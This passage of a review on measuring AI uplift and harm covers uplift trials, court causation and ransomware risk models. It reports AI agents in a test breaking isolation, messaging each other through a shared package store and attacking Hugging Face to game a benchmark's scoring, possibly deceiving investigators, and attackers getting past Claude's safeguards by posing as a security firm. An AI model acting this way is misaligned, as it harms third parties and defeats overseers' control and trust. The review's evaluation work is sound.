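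The guidelines also recommend grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to announce that AI improves performance, but it would be poor advice for a company deciding whether to keep a safeguard if the company treated any result that missed the 0.005 threshold as a reason to remove it. At that threshold, the Active Site trial would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing even the large effect its planners expected. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They call for expert review before anyone uses them to inform policy.

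### The argument over OpenAI's 2024 study

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. When there are no real effects, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss.

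This correction caused a public argument about OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). *Building an early warning system* found that people with GPT-4 scored higher than people with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI was obviously asking from the start whether the model made people more accurate. Marcus argued that a single test on all the accuracy scores together would have been significant. Walsh (2024) describes the objection to the correction as the core of the public criticism of the study.

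Marcus is right that one main test needs no correction for multiple comparisons if it is chosen in advance. But OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks, and somebody who picks the most striking result afterwards will often pick a fluke. Marcus comes close to doing this with one task, on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in the model's favour would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons. Marcus also notes that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and likens this to five coins all landing tails. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were less independent than coin tosses.

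OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 study could detect only very large effects, and it warned against relying on statistical significance alone. If 1 expert in 25 reached the high score without the model, at least 6 in 25 would have had to reach it with the model for an ordinary one-sided exact test to find a significant difference, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". This claim sets an upper limit on the effect, which requires a confidence interval whose upper end is also mild, not just a non-significant test.

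Marcus proposed a good remedy, a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which the researchers put on record before collecting data. But plans sometimes have to change. Hong and colleagues switched tests because so few people in their trial succeeded, and they also relaxed the criterion for producing the virus. They made both changes before they knew which results came from people with models, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour one answer.

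### The threshold exceedance framework

A more elaborate way of fixing the rules in advance comes from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, published the method in July 2026 together with a trial on 527 people. It works as follows:

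1. Set a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. For biological weapons, people needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field.
2. Give everyone working on the same kind of weapon the same scenario, including a budget and a profile of the attacker, and have them write a plan covering each stage.
3. Divide people into three groups. Group A plans with only the internet on the first day and revises the plan with the model on the second. Group B plans with only the internet and then stops. Group C has the model from the start.
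4. Have experts grade every plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing who had the model.
5. Compare Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B, to measure help with creating a plan. Then compare Group A's revised plans with its original ones, to measure help with improving a plan.
6. Call the uplift material if, on at least one measure, both comparisons are significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction and both gains are at least a tenth of the scale.

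Other criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and how likely the plans are to work. Gupta and colleagues compare the experts' estimates of that likelihood with the success rates of known real-world plots.

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The experts judged the model's instructions at least expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of the plans, depending on the type of weapon, which was enough to meet that criterion for all four types. A company that looked only at instruction quality would therefore have flagged all four types instead of one. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further training and better filters.

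The framework makes false alarms unlikely, but each extra requirement makes it easier to miss a real effect. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. The minimum gain is harder to reach when success is rare. A model that raised the estimated chance of success from 2 to 8 percent would have quadrupled it, yet the gain of 6 percentage points would be too small to count. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon, so the gain on that measure would have fallen short even if the plans written without the model had had no chance. A rule based on ratios as well as percentage points would avoid this problem.

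The comparison within Group A may instead overstate the model's effect. Its members had four extra hours to improve their plans, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Bringing Group B back for a second day with only the internet would fix that.

### Practical problems and remedies

Even a large trial with well-chosen thresholds can give a misleading answer. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the main difficulties and possible remedies from interviews with 16 practitioners. It sorts the difficulties by the kind of validity they threaten, but the way each difficulty arises usually determines the direction of the error.

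| Problem | Likely effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Hides help with whatever the study leaves out | Shared libraries of tasks, with scores for each step |
| Comparison group uses AI | Hides the effect | Block AI tools, and let people admit using them without penalty |
| Stand-ins for real attackers | Could go either way | Realistic incentives, and a clear statement of whom the result covers |
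| Uneven skill with AI | Usually hides the effect | Train people, and randomise within skill levels |
| Model changes during the study | Could go either way | Fixed, labelled versions |
| No blinding of participants | Usually inflates the effect | Graders who don't know who had the model |
| Secrecy | Depends on what stays secret | Fuller reports for vetted readers |
| Short shelf life | Hides the effect of later models | Repeated trials with clearly dated baselines |

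Narrow tasks are hard to avoid, because researchers have to choose one route to a harm to study anything. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers can also overestimate the overall uplift if they happen to choose a task at which models are unusually good.

Secret use of AI by the comparison group can make a trial substantially underestimate a model's effect. Suppose that 8 percent of people succeed without a model and 16 percent with one. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses a model and gets the full benefit, that group's success rate rises to 10 percent, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. The trial would then need about 530 people per group instead of 280 to detect the difference. Bonuses for success make the work more realistic, but they give the comparison group a reason to cheat. In the Active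 Site trial, which blocked AI tools on the network and on participants' devices, 4 of the 76 people without models admitted to occasional use. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students and professionals. These people may have less time than a committed attacker and try less hard, which would hide an effect. They may also get help that an attacker wouldn't, such as the facilitators who supported participants in the trial by Gupta and colleagues. Cost can also limit who takes part, as when one practitioner studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. For ordinary uses of AI, researchers can sometimes avoid recruitment by comparing people who get a product early in a staged release with people who get it later. This is of little use for biological weapons, since attacks are too rare to compare.

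Skill with AI varies between people and changes over time. A practitioner at an AI company expected that a complete beginner would gain little from a model on a task, but might succeed at it after six months of learning to use one. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish between how well people can use a model today and how well they might use it a few years after release. A short trial measures how well people use the model now, but a company deciding whether to release it may need to know how well they could use it later.

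A model can change without the researchers noticing. One practitioner saw a model begin to refuse more requests, under the same name, while the team was still designing its study. An unannounced increase in refusals would make the original version look less capable than it was, and an upgrade would make it look more capable. If everyone with AI gets the new version at the same time, as happened when GPT-5 reached participants in the Active Site trial, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result describes a changing set of models instead of one product.

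Participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot. People with one may work harder because they expect it to help, and people without one may lose heart. Both effects would make the model look more useful. People who trust the model too much may stop checking their work, which would make it look less useful. Blind grading stops graders' expectations from influencing the scores, but it can't remove these effects on participants. To keep graders blind, Gupta and colleagues removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before grading.

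Secrecy makes the other problems harder to judge. One practitioner complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were unlikely ever to be published. The public record will understate the effect if companies withhold mainly alarming results, and overstate it if they withhold mainly null results. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving more detail to vetted readers and having outside advisers judge what is too dangerous to publish.

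A trial's finding about one model can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but to repeat a trial they must recruit new participants. Those participants will also have more experience with AI, so a larger effect in the second trial might come from their experience, the new model or both.

### When people won't work without AI

A trial can also lose its comparison group. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how this happened in its trials of experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

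METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. For those ten, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable because more developers were declining to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

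When developers hold back tasks, a trial can underestimate how much time AI saves, because those tasks tend to be the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose each developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40. The average saving is 26 percent. If each developer holds back half of the 40, the measured saving will be only 20 percent, however many developers take part. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have been one reason developers held tasks back.

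METR is considering several new designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would cover less of what developers normally do. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from choosing which ones to submit, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce this selection problem, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. METR could also study records of ordinary work or ask developers how much time AI saves. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR published a survey in May 2026. Surveys are easy to run, but developers in the first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

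Trials of dangerous tasks will probably have the same problem. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, people willing to go eight weeks without it will become less typical, and those who have learned to get the most from it will be the hardest to recruit.

### Cost and timing

One of the people who ran the Active Site trial, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million. That is within the range for well-known biology benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench (an estimated $2.9 million). People were harder to find than money, because the trial needed the full attention of a team of four for more than a year.

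The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 700 people needed to detect a doubling from 6.6 percent would cost almost $9 million, and one with the 5,000 needed to detect a doubling from 1 percent would cost about $62 million. The real figures would be lower because much of the cost is fixed, but a laboratory trial of 5,000 people is hard to imagine. Choosing tasks that more people can finish, or giving participants more time, would be a cheaper way to increase statistical power.

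Timing is a bigger obstacle than money. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. The METR post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models. Companies would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show how far to trust the benchmarks. Testing several models in one trial saves money, but if participants can switch freely between them, the result won't show which model helped.

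The proposal depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model already on the market is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't work if even a few months would be too dangerous, or if people have already downloaded the model's weights, so the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

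## What incidents and court cases can show

Trials are slow and need participants who are willing to work without AI. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems and can include real harm, which researchers running a trial have to prevent. But these records seldom show whether the harm would have happened without AI, because nobody assigns people at random to use it. The circumstances of a few incidents do provide a comparison almost as good as a trial's.

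### What a misuse report leaves out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the more detailed accounts of misuse from an AI company. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

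The report is good evidence that real attackers wanted to use Claude, got past its safeguards and broke into real targets with it, which capability tests can't settle. But the report doesn't show how many of those break-ins depended on Claude. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and state-sponsored hackers were breaking into organisations long before language models existed.

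The share of the work that a model does is also different from uplift. If the same people would have attacked 10 organisations by hand in the same time, Claude tripled the number of attempts. If they would have attacked all 30 with ordinary automated tools, Claude mainly saved them labour. To know which is true, one would need to know how many targets the group attacked before it had Claude and how many of those attacks succeeded, but Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service.

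### The surge of Grok images

A sudden change in how people can use a model lets researchers compare the same place before and after it. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit posted images with one click using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many people used the feature to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

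Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the images that Grok posted before and after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period, and estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that there were about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

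X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues say the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no later count. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports the change as a share of the images it sampled.

| Period | What the researchers measured | Result |
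|---|---|---|
| Nine days before 31 December | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
| 31 December to 8 January | All images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December to 1 January | Share showing people in minimal clothing | About half |
| 13 to 14 January | Share showing people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |

Nobody counted the sexualised images of women in the nine days before the surge, but there were at most 311,762, the total number of images in that period. The 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the next nine days were almost six times that total.

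The available figures make it very unlikely that the increase came merely from people moving to Grok from other tools, which could have meant no added harm on balance. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. If every user of those sites had switched to Grok, they would have accounted for only about 1 percent of its output. This comparison leaves out private apps, but their output would have needed to be enormous to change the conclusion.

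The evidence is weaker on why Grok caused the surge, because the one-click feature, Musk's post and the sight of other people's requests all arrived within days of each other. Other image tools could make similar pictures. CIR's *Grok'd* points out that those with basic filters were far less visibly abused, though they also didn't post their results to a social network. The surge therefore shows what happened when a company offered this model in this form and with this much publicity, but not that Grok was better than its rivals at altering photographs. In the chain from capability to harm, Grok mostly increased the number of attempts.

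The fall after the restrictions supports the same conclusion, since any other explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall. A fad could explain both, because fads fade on their own. The fall is also partly a change in what outsiders could see. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit images than its account on X, and TechSpot reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images on X without posting a public request. Nobody outside the company knows how many images people made privately.

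The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the requests, so its count of 3 million includes pictures that people made of themselves or of consenting adults. Even a small fraction of that number would be a great many victims. An image made without consent harms the person in it as soon as it is public, so, unlike with a laboratory protocol, there are no further steps to estimate.

### When the model itself does the harm

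In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat. In their written reasoning, many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and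 a few expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models compromised Hugging Face's systems and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. No person was planning the attack, so it would not have happened without the models, and no comparison group is needed to establish that. When a person does plan an attack, investigators have to ask whether that person could have carried it out with a search engine or a different model.

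It is harder to say why the agents did it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The shared package store let them communicate. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it was testing hacking ability. One researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

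The incident is weak evidence about the risk from products people can buy. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public but normally runs with its filters on.

Researchers can repeat an incident of this kind as an experiment, which they can't do with a human crime. They could give the same model a thousand solvable tasks and a thousand impossible ones in a sealed copy of the test, and count how often it tries to break out in each case. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to reproduce such behaviour in similar situations, and ideally to remove parts of the training data and see what changes.

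METR also warns that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The researchers caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. These problems cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives than on the finding that they carried out the attack, which OpenAI confirms.

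### Access that arrives at different times

Economists often study a product's effects when it reaches some people before others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during live chats. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

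The method compares the changes in two groups. Suppose that workers with early access go from 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2. The assistant's estimated effect is 0.3, because the other 0.2 would probably have happened anyway. This works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, which may be false if managers gave it first to teams that were already improving.

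Researchers can measure a product's harm by comparing people who have received it with people who are still waiting for it. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health worsened at colleges that had just received it, relative to colleges that were still waiting. AI companies usually release a chatbot to most of the world on the same day, so researchers can't make this comparison. Some of the companies' restrictions are more useful for research. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. Researchers with the right health records could compare users just below that age with users just above it.

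When no comparison group is available, researchers sometimes build one. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images. In spring 2025, a large deepfake forum shut down around the time the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. The researchers compared the board with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other boards that had followed a similar trend. Posts rose well above the control, and the researchers concluded that the shutdown and the vote caused the rise.

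That conclusion is too confident, because the p-value was 0.10 and the effects of two events at nearly the same time can't be separated. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote. The result is still a reason to suspect that people may go elsewhere when one source closes, and therefore to be careful about interpreting the fall in Grok's images.

### Chatbots and mental health

Claims that chatbots drive people to suicide or psychosis have none of these advantages. The harms were common before chatbots, they have many causes, and people who are already unwell may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

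OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. How ChatGPT responds to people in crisis therefore matters a great deal, but these figures can't establish whether it puts people in crisis, because nobody knows how many of these users would have been suicidal or psychotic without it.

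Surveys don't provide a comparable figure. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure is yearly and based on Americans' own reports, whereas OpenAI's is weekly and comes from software that scans conversations around the world. OpenAI also said that an update had cut the share of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent, but that measures the replies, not what happened to the users.

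Individual tragedies can't establish a trend, as a rough calculation shows. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them a year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to it in their last days. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, 720 more people would die each year, but the increase would be too small to notice in the total.

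*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The differences between these conditions were small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. People who used it more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

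The last finding doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also couldn't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. At the worldwide rate, a group of that size would have less than a 1 percent chance of even one suicide in four weeks.

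Later studies have different gaps. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 20,000 people and found that daily users of AI had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. It measured use and depression at the same time, so either could have come first. In Denmark, psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose notes described possible harm from chatbots, most often worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because some of the delusions would have worsened anyway.

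At least one randomised trial, however, found that a chatbot improved mental health. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more in the Therabot group. Clinicians helped design Therabot and staff monitored its messages, so the trial provides little evidence about a general chatbot that a distressed teenager uses alone. But it does make it hard to defend a blanket claim that talking to chatbots damages mental health.

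The evidence shows that some people in serious danger talk to chatbots and that a chatbot can respond badly, but it doesn't establish whether chatbots have raised or lowered the suicide rate.

### What courts ask

In most American cases about a single death, the family has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct, which lawyers call but-for causation. If there is real doubt about whether a product can cause that kind of harm in anyone, the family must also show that it can. The court doesn't need to know the effect on the whole population.

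California courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This means that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm and that it was more than a remote or trivial factor, though it need not be the only cause. The test usually includes the but-for requirement, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for separate causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house.

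The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Much of what each side says could be true. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they might also have made him more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence. The court has an advantage over most that hear claims about drugs or chemicals, because the conversations survive. They can show what ChatGPT wrote, when, and how he responded, but not what he would have done if it had answered differently or if he had talked to someone else.

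Many court cases may end without establishing whether an AI model caused the harm, because a settlement doesn't decide that question. In January 2026, for example, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' claims over suicides and other harm to teenagers.

At least eight American states have also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's complaint, filed in June 2026, combines claims of negligence and strict liability with claims of deceptive business practices. A verdict's value as evidence depends on which claims succeed, because a state can generally win penalties for deception by proving that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that the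 product caused any particular death.

In its suit over a mass school shooting, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The court would have to decide another counterfactual: whether a report would have led someone to prevent the shooting. The province's theory could hold even if ChatGPT did not help or encourage the attacker.

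### "More likely than not" as a number

Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and some have translated this into a risk ratio. If 100 people in some group would suffer a harm without an exposure and 100 × R suffer it with the exposure, the excess is 100 × (R − 1). The share of the exposed cases that the excess represents is therefore

(R − 1) / R

| Risk ratio | Excess share of cases |
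|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.42 | 30% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

On this reasoning, a claimant needs a ratio above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court in California applied that rule to families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. They had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they lost. A claimant relying on the American survey of AI use and depression would fall well short of that ratio. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, the excess share would be at most about 23 percent.

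The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argue in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000) that the excess share is not the probability that the exposure caused one person's harm, partly because an exposure can bring forward a harm that would have happened later. Suppose that 100 in 10,000 people would become severely depressed within five years without a chatbot, and 142 would with one. The excess share is 42 of the 142 cases, or about 30 percent. But the chatbot may also have made the other 100 people ill two years earlier. It would then have harmed all 142, and a study that counted cases only after five years would not reveal this.

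The ratio is also an average over people who may differ greatly. Suppose a tenth of users are vulnerable, and the chatbot multiplies their risk by 5.2 while leaving everyone else's unchanged. If the two groups start with the same risk, the overall ratio is again 1.42. The excess share is 81 percent among the vulnerable users and zero among the rest, so the 30 percent figure is wrong for both groups.

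A sound study with a ratio above 2 is therefore good evidence for a claimant who resembles the people in it. A ratio below 2 is much weaker evidence against a claimant, because the formula leaves out harm that the exposure hastened and cases that were offset in the totals by people the exposure protected. In the invented trial described earlier, with success rates of 12 and 8 percent, the formula gives one third, the lowest value in the possible range. Courts that treat 2 as a strict minimum will reject some claims that are probably true.

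### California's suit over the break-in

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state claims that this was a public nuisance and violated its unfair competition law. It wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

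CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the hack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also described it as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that the 80 are times OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, so they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state's case depends on the claim that proper safeguards would have prevented the attack. METR's investigation offers some support for this claim. In late June, agents had already gained administrator access to the shared package store and were leaving one another messages there. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had given the agents access and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating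 through the store again the next day. METR also thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this.

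## From a trial result to an estimate of risk

A court asks whether a product caused a harm that has already happened. A government preparing for future attacks needs to know how much more harm to expect, and a trial provides only one of the numbers in that calculation. Suppose 10 people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. That gives 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. A trial then finds that a model multiplies people's chances by 1.4. If the model also brings in five more attackers a year, the expected number of successes becomes

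15 × 0.0014 = 0.021

or about one every 48 years. The risk has risen by a factor of 2.1, but the trial would show only the 1.4, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

### When people fail at the next step

A trial can also make the risk look larger than it is. Suppose the 0.1 percent chance comes from two steps: 1 attacker in 100 makes the weapon, and 1 in 10 of those releases it effectively. A model that doubles the number who make the weapon would double the risk only if the extra people were as good at releasing it, and people who needed a model to make it may be worse. If only 1 in 50 of them releases it effectively, the overall chance rises from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, an increase of a fifth.

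The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the cult made the sarin but never worked out how to spread it as planned, and that the planned release could have killed hundreds or thousands. Better advice on the release might therefore have added far more deaths than better chemistry advice, but a laboratory trial would measure only help with the chemistry.

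Defences reduce the total too. In the opening example, a rule that stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut the expected number from 0.021 to 0.0105 a year, almost what it was before the model. The model would still multiply the risk by 2.1, because with the rule and no model the number would be 0.005.

Three defences that each stop half of all attacks would let through only one in eight, if getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the others. A capable model could make that assumption false by advising an attacker on all three. In a RAND (2026) podcast, the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says one of the three main risks from AI in biology is that it could help people get round biosecurity controls.

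### A ransomware calculation from start to finish

Analysts put these quantities together in a risk model, which is a set of linked estimates rather than an AI system. The research organisation SaferAI built nine of them for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. These are the estimates for a world where AI gives the criminals no real help:

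| Quantity | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | Reports on ransomware gangs, narrowed by assumptions |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | What ten people could manage, and past successes |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps with a 50 to 90 percent chance each |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Company surveys and ransom reports |

Multiplying them gives a loss of about $102 million a year.

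The researchers estimated that there were 10 groups by starting with an assumed 700 criminals and gangs, then estimating what share had the right size, targets and methods. For the share that both steal and encrypt data, they used 40 percent, but the figures they found ranged from 30 to 96 percent, partly because sources counted different things. Using 80 percent would have doubled both the number of groups and the estimated loss.

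Three methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and the researchers settled on 200. The two higher estimates assumed that about 10 percent of attacks succeed. They would have been about 550 and 625 with the 6.4 percent success rate in the table.

The researchers could check the ransom part of the result against recorded payments. Their estimates imply about $2.1 million in ransoms per group each year. Across all such criminals, that comes to about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments recorded worldwide in 2024. But ransoms make up only about a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the cost of recovering from the attack, which this check doesn't cover.

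The researchers then used the benchmarks to estimate most of the quantities again for criminals who have AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, points out that no cybersecurity benchmark links its scores to specific threats. It argues that the first risk models must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses to estimate the risks of power plants.

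SaferAI gave experts a benchmark task, such as finding a flaw in real software, and asked them to imagine an AI that could do it. The experts then estimated quantities such as how many groups would attack in that case and how often they would succeed. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range for ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They discussed their first answers and then gave final ones. To combine the answers, a computer drew a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times.

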